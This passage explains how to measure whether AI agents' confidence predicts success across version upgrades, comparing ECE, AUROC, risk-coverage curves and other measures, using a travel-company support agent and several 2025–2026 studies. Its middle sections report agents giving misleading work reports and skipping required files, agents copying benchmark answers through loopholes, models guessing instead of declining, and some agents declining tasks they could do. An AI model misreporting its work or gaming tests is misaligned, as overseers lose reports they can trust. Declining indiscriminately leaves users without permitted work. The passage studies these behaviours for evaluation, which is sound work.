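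When curves cross, a single number can't settle which agent is better. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 image classifiers and found the area under the curve very sensitive to accuracy, even after subtracting the smallest area possible at that accuracy. They prefer to fix the required accuracy and compare coverage when a company knows what it needs. For example, a travel company that wants 93% of its unchecked results to be right can get that on 77% of cases with the old version, but the new version can't reach 93% at any threshold.

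*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) divides the accepted failures by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. At a given threshold this is the unflagged failure rate from the previous section, 5% for the old version and 7% for the new. The area under the resulting curve has a simple formula:

area = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The area is 0.048 for the old version and 0.041 for the new one, and lower is better. Averaged over every possible threshold, the new version produces fewer unflagged failures, but it produces more at the threshold the company uses. The formula also shows that capability alone changes the area, which falls from 0.15 to 0.05 for the agent that always says 0.95.

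### Looking only at the failures

The most direct way to keep capability out of the comparison is to ignore the successes. The team collects the failures and works out the share that the agent left unflagged:

unflagged share = unflagged failures / all failures

This is 1 − *f* in the previous section's notation. The mean confidence on failures is also useful because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It rises from 0.69 to 0.85 with the support agent's upgrade.

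The table compares the two versions with a hypothetical one in the middle. The hypothetical version succeeds on 90% of cases but has the same confidence as the old version on successes and on failures.

| | Old version, 80% success | Old version, raised to 90% | New version, 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.070 | −0.008 | 0.008 |
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Brier score | 0.114 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
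| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| Unflagged share of failures | 25% | 25% | 70% |

AUROC and the unflagged share are the same in the first two columns, so they pass the test. The middle column also gives a fairer standard for the other measures. ECE improved from 0.070 in the old version to 0.044 in the new one, but an upgrade that changed only capability would have lowered it to 0.026.

Yang and colleagues make the same adjustment in the other direction, reweighting the more accurate model's results until its success rate matches the other's. Here, each of the new version's successes would count 0.89 times and each failure twice. Its ECE would then be 0.101 and its Brier score 0.163, both clearly worse than the old version's. They call this a *ranking reversal*. Such reversals were common when they compared open models on question-answering tests, especially where accuracy differed by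 more than ten points. They did not test agents, and counting each failure twice gives no new information about failures.

Because an unflagged share on its own favours caution, the team should report the share of successes flagged next to it.

Grading errors can also make calibration appear to change when only capability has changed. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct results, those cases are counted as failures, and the agent will have been confident in most of them. An agent that flags 75% of its real failures and 10% of its successes leaves 25% of its real failures unflagged. With this grader, that share would appear to be 30% at 80% success and 68% at 99% success, where the wrongly failed cases outnumber the real failures two to one. Cacioli's automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, the model whose confidence had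 seemed the most informative of four dropped to third.

### Tasks that both versions failed

Counting only failures removes the effect of having more successes, but the result still depends on which failures remain. In the earlier example, an upgrade that only repaired 100 flagged failures doubled the share of failures that went unflagged, even though the agent left no new failures unflagged.

AUROC has the same weakness. If the repaired cases in that example get the same mix of confidences as other successes, AUROC falls from 0.825 to 0.70, even though the agent rates every remaining failure as before. More than half of the fall to 0.60 could therefore come from repairs.

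This may explain why researchers disagree about AUROC. Galil and colleagues recommend it for comparing models of different accuracy, arguing that it evens out the difference. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) rejects such comparisons because each model makes different mistakes, so detecting them is a different problem for each model. *The future of metacognition research*, a review of human studies, also warns that AUROC remains sensitive to task performance. AUROC stays the same when only the proportion of successes changes, but an upgrade usually changes the kind of failure as well. It is easiest to interpret when accuracy barely changes, as in the experiments in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025).

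A partial remedy is to compare the versions on tasks that both failed. Suppose 60 of the new version's 100 failures are on tasks the old version also failed, and the new version flags 18 of those 60. If the old version flagged 20 of them, the agent is about as good as before at recognising these failures, and its overall flag rate fell mainly because the mix of failures changed. If the old version flagged 45, the new version flags 27 fewer failures on the same tasks. The totals in the earlier table fit both cases, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the agent.

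Yang and colleagues also keep the tasks that both models got right, where a difference in confidence can reveal new false alarms. In their comparisons, the two groups together typically covered 78% of the questions. The company should look separately at the tasks where only one version succeeded, particularly the 40 that only the old version got right.

Both versions may fail the same task for different reasons. The old version may have failed a refund because the payment tool timed out, and the new one because it misread the policy. Outcomes also vary between runs, so some tasks will count as shared failures by chance. Running each task several times makes it possible to pick those that both versions usually fail.

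The team can show both versions the same finished cases, some right and some wrong, and ask how likely each case is to be correct. Because both versions judge the same mistakes, their capability at the original task can't affect the mix of right and wrong cases. But the test measures how well an agent judges a record it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own work. Yang and colleagues, who run this test with a common pool of answers, recommend it only as a diagnostic.

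### The measures compared

In the last column, "capability alone" means that the success rate changes while confidence on successes and on failures keeps the same distribution.

| Measure | What it answers | What it hides | Does capability alone move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | At which confidence levels is the agent wrong about itself? | Number of cases per point | Yes |
| Overconfidence gap | Is confidence too high on average? | Errors that cancel | Yes |
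| ECE | How far is confidence from the success rate? | Ranking; effects of bins and small samples | Yes |
| Brier score | How accurate is each confidence as a forecast? | Which of its three parts changed | Yes |
| AUROC | Do successes get higher confidence than failures? | Overconfidence; differences in task difficulty | No, but different failures do |
| Risk–coverage curve | How many errors are among the results accepted? | Whether capability or ranking improved | Yes |
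| Unflagged share of failures | How many failures does the agent miss? | False alarms | No, but different failures and grading errors do |
| Unflagged share on tasks both failed | Does the new version miss failures that the old one caught? | New failures | Largely no, though the mistakes may differ |

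## How does an evaluator find out how confident an agent is?

All the measures in the previous section use confidence scores, and those scores depend on how the evaluator gets them. Asking the agent how confident it is works with any model, but other methods need a record of the run, the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or its internal calculations.

### Asking for a number

The travel company's agent records its confidence because its prompt tells it to. The company has to define success in that prompt, or the agent may rate its confidence in something else. If a refund reached the customer but the agent skipped a confirmation that the policy requires, the agent could reasonably record 0.95 while the company counts the case as a failure. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) therefore includes a definition of success for each type of task in its prompts.

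*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) does the same for customer-service agents, and counts partial completion, skipped confirmations and actions nobody requested as failures. In one of its prompts, a scoring model guesses whether the agent succeeded and gives the probability that this guess is right. If the guess is "no" with a probability of 0.90, the confidence that the agent succeeded is 0.10, but an evaluator who kept only the number would wrongly record it as 0.90.

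The wording of the question matters too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions, with different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 10, percentages) and different key words ("probability", "certainty", "confidence"). On its measure of stability, where higher is better, stated confidence scored 0.913 across these versions, compared with 0.986 when only other parts of the prompt varied. In *Look It Up* (2025), by contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet each gave similar scores under two wordings of the question on 100 queries, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation would be just as high if one wording raised every score by 0.2, so this result is stronger evidence that the ranking of the scores is stable than that their calibration is.

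Some agents give no confidence number, and the evaluator has to decide how to score those cases. Hathidara treated every missing or unreadable confidence as 0.5. On an online-shopping test, the small model in that study gave a readable number only 8% of the time before training, so nearly all its confidence scores were tied at 0.5. Under this rule, an upgrade that only improved the agent's formatting would change its calibration results.

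### Before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues compared different times for asking agents how confident they are. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average.

The estimates came from a second agent that used the same model as the first. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the attempt, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code. In a separate condition, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

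| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after a review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
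| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average estimate was far above the success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher.

For all three models, the second agent's estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after a review, although it had less information before the attempt. One explanation is that finished code looks convincing. On one task, the second agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

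The differences in AUROC are small compared with the intervals, which are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Only one interval lies entirely above chance (0.5), and only barely. The experiment is much better evidence of overconfidence than of the best time to ask an agent how confident it is.

During the attempt, confidence fell whether or not the agent went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters. For each model, the averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same period because the falling estimates came closer to its success rate of 27%. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

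### Looking for bugs

When the second agent had to look for bugs, ECE improved for all three models, including from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But these estimates were so overconfident that any instruction that lowered all of them would have improved ECE.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug search had added information by calculating how far each task's estimate dropped compared with the ordinary review, then averaging the drops separately for solved and failed tasks. If the two averages are equal, the new prompt has only lowered the estimates. If the average drop is larger for failed tasks, the prompt has also helped the second agent recognise failures.

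For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates dropped by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the bug search added essentially nothing. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reached an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug search. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since a correction that gave every task a 35% chance would have an ECE of zero.)

The drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini and 8 and 16 for Claude, and AUROC rose for both. These results suggest that the bug search added information for two of the models, but with so few successes they could also be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

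A uniform drop would still matter to the travel company. If a new prompt lowered all the support agent's scores by 0.16, its scores of 0.95 would become 0.79, and staff would have to check every case.

A reviewer might also be biased towards work by the model it is built on. In a check on 25 tasks, the GPT reviewer gave GPT's code an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. But the Gemini reviewer also rated GPT's code higher, at 91% to 72%. GPT solved more of the tasks, so some of the difference in ratings was justified.

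In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found a small bias on factual questions. Models gave their own wrong answers about 0.04 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, even without being told whose answers they were rating. Kim and Kang also cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) for the finding that a chat model is less confident in an answer it wrote if the prompt presents that answer as the user's.

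A larger problem for reviews is that the models gave plausible wrong answers only 0.06 less confidence, on average, than right ones. On one set of questions, putting a correct answer in a more standard form raised confidence by 0.11.

### Asking at every step

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got better results by asking the agent that did the work. Their agents answered difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit. The researchers tested five open models on three sets of questions, with eight runs per question.

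Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but only about 0.60 halfway through a run. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through might refer to an approach that the agent later dropped. For one model, the researchers also tried asking for confidence after the agent's reasoning and in a separate call, and stated confidence again became informative only near the end.

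The agents were still overconfident at the last step, with an average confidence of 65% and a success rate of about 31%. At a threshold of 0.80, which the travel company also uses, 95% of the flagged results were failures, but only 46% of all failures were flagged.

These agents did much better than the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, whose AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58. Programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because three of Li's models reached 0.79 to 0.87 on 89 command-line tasks. Li's agents rated their own runs and could see the history, while the reviewers saw only the task, the code and the proposed change. That may explain the gap, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

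### Doubt about the request

Low confidence may mean the task is hard or the request is unclear. If a customer asks to move a flight to Friday and there are three flights that day, the agent should ask which one the customer wants before handing the case to staff.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, published in June 2026, Matsnev had agents give two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. When the doubt reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as a colour or the name of an object. The models were also tested with two prompts that asked for a single confidence score, one that discarded the score after each step and one that kept it in the agent's history.

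Matsnev scored the agents' questions with F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about. On the household tasks, average F1 was 0.39 when the agent discarded its single confidence number, 0.50 when it kept that number, and 0.68 when it had two separate numbers. The corresponding averages on the shopping tasks were 0.18, 0.21 and 0.46. The extra number made little difference to how well confidence in the action predicted failure.

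It may also have made the agents slightly less capable. Over these tasks and three standard benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% and then 27.0% with the additional requests. Matsnev calls this *capability dilution* and attributes it to agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear. But each average comes from about 2,500 runs, so a drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. All three prompts also asked for a confidence, so the experiment can't show how asking for a single number affects the success rate. The travel company could measure that effect by rerunning its test tasks without the confidence question.

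### Signs in the agent's behaviour

An evaluator can also look for flags in the agent's messages and compare its claims with a log of its actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

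Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted in the files. An unread file is therefore a useful warning even when the agent gives none. The travel company could search its logs for refunds the agent issued without opening the fare rules. The logs can show that the agent opened the rules, but not that it applied them correctly.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may complete a task and still misdescribe what it saw or did. If an agent issues a correct refund but claims to have read rules it never opened, the company should count the case as a success when it measures calibration and record the false claim separately.

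### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write next. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can average the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, or calculate the *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads the probability over many tokens. The evaluator can also ask a model to answer TRUE or FALSE to whether the agent succeeded, and use the probability of TRUE as the confidence. These methods are harder to apply to commercial models, because most providers don't share the probabilities.

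The probability a model gives to a word is different from the probability that its work is right. A model may be almost certain that "your refund is" should continue with "on its way", whether or not the payment went through. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the confidence stated at the last step predicted success better than every token-based measure in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

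Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the prompt that preceded them when measuring the probabilities. The answers had an average probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so on average it looked better than token probabilities under the first prompt and worse under the second. Which method did better clearly changed between prompts in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The questions were short and factual, and the effect on agents may be larger or smaller.

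### Features of the whole run

An average over the whole run doesn't show how the probabilities changed during it. Some researchers therefore train a small statistical model to predict success from features such as the first and last probabilities, how much the probabilities varied, and the number of steps in the run.

Run length can make these predictors seem better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones than they are. Matsnev combined the confidences from each step of a run by taking their geometric mean. On standard household tasks with GPT-5.1, this gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the agent's confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs had more steps, and the geometric mean of random numbers between 0 and 1 tends to fall as more are added. A long run is a legitimate warning sign, but an upgrade that makes the agent faster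 could change run length without changing how well the agent can judge its own work.

The evaluator can also run the same task several times and see whether the results agree. Li and colleagues ran each question eight times and found that agreement usually predicted success less well than a single stated confidence. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. The travel company would have to do the repeated runs on a test system to avoid refunding a real customer eight times.

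### Inside the model

An evaluator with access to the model itself can record its *internal representations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The evaluator can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from these numbers.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tested two such probes on three small open programming models, using 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database tasks and 971 Python tasks. One probe used the representations at the end of each action, averaged over the run. The other used 28 measures of how the representations changed during the run. The researchers tested the probes only on runs they had not used for training.

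Average token probabilities gave AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.70 across the nine combinations of model and task type. A predictor that used 48 features describing how these probabilities changed over the run reached 0.58 to 0.80, and the probe on the agent's actions reached 0.65 to 0.84. One of the two probes had the highest AUROC in every combination.

The lowest ECEs in the study, 0.002 and 0.006, came from average token probabilities that predicted success at about the level of chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.48. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have rated these confidence estimates the best.

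Mammen and colleagues did not compare the probes with asking the agent how confident it is, so it remains unclear whether the additional access is worth the trouble. They also needed runs with known outcomes to train a separate probe for each model. After an upgrade to a new model, a team would normally have to train a new probe, and any change in the results could come from that probe rather than the model. Even a good probe measures what an evaluator can extract from the model, which may be more than the agent reports.

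### Training an agent to predict its own failure

In an October 2026 study, Hathidara tried to make an agent's stated confidence more accurate through training. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in a text simulation and stated its confidence at every step. Its reward was higher the closer that confidence was to the eventual outcome. Across four variants of this reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

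Much of this improvement came from learning to report low confidence. Failed runs had more steps than successful ones, so only 6% of all steps belonged to a successful run. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

Besides recognising easy tasks, an agent may get a good AUROC because it can tell that an attempt is going well, or only because the run is nearly over. Hathidara used different comparisons to separate these explanations:

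| Comparison | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks by their average confidence, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The agent seems to have become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. There is little sign that it became better at telling a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task, but only 15 to 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt to compare. In a text-based game, the agent did get better at telling them apart in the first few steps, but Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward caused this.

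### Comparing two versions

Training also changed which method worked best. In a separate experiment with recorded runs of the text-based game, the untrained model's token entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for its stated confidence. After training, the AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.72, while the AUROC for token entropy fell to 0.40, worse than chance. A team using only token entropy would have concluded that training had made the agent worse at recognising failure, while a team using only stated confidence would have concluded that the agent had improved.

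A team comparing two versions of an agent should therefore use the same method for both, then repeat the comparison with a second method. This means using the same wording, scale and definition of success each time, asking at the same point in the run, and treating missing answers the same way. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, changing only the prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE by 0.12. If a team had introduced the bug-finding prompt together with a new model, it could have credited the model with that improvement.

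If the upgrade includes a new confidence prompt, the team can run both models with both prompts to see how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the prompt. When a second copy of the agent reviews the results, the upgrade replaces the reviewer too, so each version should review the results of both.

The second method should be of a different kind from the first. For example, an evaluator who has tested stated confidence could then compare the agent's claims with its logs. If both methods show a decline, the method is less likely to be the cause. If only the stated-confidence results get worse, the agent may have changed how it uses the scale. That still matters to the travel company, because its staff see only the confidence the agent records in production. The company should set its threshold using the production prompt, since Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted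 to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another.

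## Does calibration improve when agents are upgraded?

The evidence is mixed, so a team has to measure calibration at every upgrade. Newer agents generally state a confidence closer to their success rate than older agents did, but much of that improvement comes from succeeding more often. Newer agents also seem to be better at recognising their own failures on some tasks but not others.

### Princeton's tests

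The broadest comparison is a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, posted in February 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its first version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Each model ran as a customer-service agent on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks (the researchers left out 24 with faulty answer keys) and as a general assistant on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Each model attempted every task five times.

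After each attempt, the researchers gave the agent the full record of its run and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt told it to consider, among other things, whether it had run into any errors. If the reply contained no readable number, a program estimated the confidence from how many errors occurred in the run.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in April 2024, stood out for discrimination even though it was one of the oldest models in the study.

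Rabanser and colleagues suggest a reason the two benchmarks differ. A τ-bench agent has a limited set of actions and a simulated customer who reacts to them, and the agent may be able to judge from those reactions whether the task is going well. An agent searching the open web gets less feedback. Advani's results fit this explanation, since agents' claims of success were most often true where the simulated customer could check the outcome.

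Newer models may have a lower AUROC on GAIA simply because they stopped failing the tasks where failure was easiest to recognise, as in the earlier hypothetical upgrade that only made repairs. The lower score doesn't have to mean that they lost an ability.

The final version of the paper covers 15 models, including the newly added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It reports that discrimination improved in some recent models and regressed in others. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 stood out as well calibrated, but Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released five months later, was the only model consistently underconfident. If the travel company made that upgrade and saw the same change on refunds, its staff would spend more time checking correct results.

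The researchers also fixed their GAIA software between the two versions. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the team updates with new results, agents had been able to open a file containing the answers, and many went straight to copies of the answers online. An agent that copies a correct answer has good reason to be confident, so these loopholes may have made some agents look better calibrated than they were.

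### How much of the improvement is accuracy?

An agent that keeps stating the same confidence will look better calibrated as it succeeds more often. Princeton's figures suggest that this accounts for much of the improvement.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton publish a page of scores for each agent, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These pages give before-and-after figures for two upgrades, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pages list calibration as 1 − ECE, but the table shows ECE. The last column estimates each agent's average confidence by adding its success rate and ECE. The estimate is exact if the agent is overconfident at every confidence level, and too high otherwise. The researchers describe all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench, so the estimates are probably close.

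| | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The success rate nearly quadruples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the estimated confidence hardly changes, so neither upgrade seems to have lowered the agent's confidence. If confidence had stayed the same, the upgrade from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 would have lowered ECE to about 0.08, slightly below the 0.11 that Princeton measured.

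The two upgrades differed in AUROC. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at separating its successes from its failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku was hardly better than Claude 3 Haiku, and both scored below 0.5, which means they tended to be more confident when they failed than when they succeeded. A team that looked only at ECE would have seen a large improvement in both upgrades.

These comparisons are rough. There were only 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its attempts, so its AUROC depends on few failures. The two Haiku results come from different rounds of testing. Princeton lists GPT-5.2 separately from a version set to medium reasoning, so a difference in settings may explain part of GPT-5.5's advantage. The final paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even a modest ability to raise their accuracy on τ-bench by setting aside low-confidence results, a more guarded conclusion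 than an AUROC of 0.72 might suggest.

The GAIA scores show a similar pattern. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists 15 agents, which the next table sorts by accuracy into three groups of five.

| | Average success rate | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 26% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Middle five | 44% | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Five most accurate | 72% | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Calibration improves with accuracy (a correlation of 0.77 across the 15 agents), but discrimination does not (−0.32, which could easily be chance with so few agents). The three most accurate agents have an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the other twelve.

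The study's headline score for predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher accuracy alone raises it. On the same page, one agent with a success rate of 79.2% scores 0.80, and another with a success rate of 33.2% scores 0.78. The second agent has better calibration (an ECE of 0.19 against 0.21) and much better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.57), but a company that ranked the two by the headline score would put the first agent ahead.

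### Results by difficulty

GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels. A Level 1 task takes one or two steps, a Level 2 task three to five, and a Level 3 task six or more. On average across the models, calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on harder tasks, although the models differed considerably.

Part of the loss of calibration is expected, since agents fail more often on hard tasks. The loss of discrimination is more informative because a lower success rate does not by itself reduce AUROC.

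These results compare easy tasks with hard ones, so they don't show how an upgrade affects calibration on easy tasks. A team planning an upgrade needs to compare the same easy tasks before and after. Suppose an upgrade raised an agent's ECE from 0.05 to 0.08 on Level 1 and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.20 on Level 3. The agent would still be better calibrated on Level 1 than on Level 3, and its overall ECE would probably improve, but its calibration on Level 1 would be worse than before the upgrade. GAIA's levels are also based on the number of steps and tools a task requires, and an agent may often fail a task that has only two steps.

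### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues note that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They also used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and other software could produce a different pattern. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability can be separated from capability in other ways.

A reviewer on PREreview, a website for reviews of unpublished papers, objects to using self-reported confidence, which is often poorly calibrated and changes with the wording of the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues used it because the other methods are impractical for most customers of commercial models. Self-reported confidence is the right thing to test for the travel company, because its staff see the stated number. The objection is stronger when the study compares models, because one prompt may suit some models better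 than others.

The reviewer also questions the overall reliability score, which weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. A bank and a research assistant would presumably want different weights. The choice of weights matters more for the study's claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy than for its separate results on calibration and discrimination.

Princeton reports that the models it added for the final version were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. The tracker's newest models date from spring 2026, so it can't show whether the pattern continues in the models released that autumn.

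### Knowing when to decline

Some agents express doubt by declining a task. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether the agents they tested did this without being asked, and found large differences. Some mostly declined tasks they would have failed, while others declined more indiscriminately. Agents that frequently declined avoided more failures but also gave up on tasks they could have completed.

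*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler test of the same behaviour in more recent models, with 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It tests recall, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still fail to detect that a payment tool timed out.

The test reports accuracy separately from what its makers call the *hallucination rate*:

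hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This measure closely resembles the unflagged share of failures, with declining as the flag, and it has the same weaknesses. It favours models that decline a lot, and it can rise when the only change in a model is that it has learned the answers to questions it used to decline.

Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, calculates a net score by giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. Two of the published figures are therefore enough to work out the rest, as the table does for three models. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the original test. Those for the other two models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*,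 the revised test of October 2026.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (original test) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

(Rounding explains why one row adds up to 101%.) Between these two generations of Google's Gemini, accuracy rose slightly and the hallucination rate fell from 88% to 11%. The revision of the test is unlikely to explain these improvements. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' accuracy and would hide part of any gain in accuracy. Removing them should have less effect on the hallucination rate, which excludes questions that a model gets right.

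Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a lower net score, because when it lacks the right answer it usually gives a wrong one rather than no answer. If the travel company upgraded from a model like Gemini 4 Carbon to one like Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy would rise by about nine percentage points, but the number of wrong answers would more than quadruple.

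This behaviour can change quickly, as it did between versions of xAI's Grok. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 had set a record by avoiding a wrong answer on 78% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, although it trailed the leading models in overall performance. By April, Artificial Analysis listed a second version with a hallucination rate of 17%, down from 22%. The lower rate could mean that the second version was better at recognising gaps in its knowledge, or only that it declined more questions.

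There is little sign that developers train their models on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across the 86 models in the revised test at its launch, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing, which could explain why a more capable model would still guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests will tend to select models that guess.

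Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for an answer with a probability *p* of being right is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. The net score on AA-Omniscience has the one-point penalty.

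The size of the penalty can change which model looks best. In the comparison that OpenAI published with this argument, o4-mini scored two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. A one-point penalty would give o4-mini −51 and the newer model −4. Among the models in the table above, Claude Fable 5.1 leads when wrong answers cost nothing. With a three-point penalty, its score would be about 2, compared with about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon. (A model told about the larger penalty might decline more often, so these scores only show how the rule works.)

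Tests for agents have the same flaw. On a τ-bench task that requires changing a booking, an agent that hands the customer to a colleague scores zero, and so does one that cancels the wrong flight. The travel company would want to reward the first agent and penalise the second.

The argument explains why a developer might produce a model that guesses, but that outcome isn't inevitable. Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview and is no less accurate. Developers may have started to train for this behaviour once a public test measured it, but the scores alone don't prove it.

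### How training changes confidence

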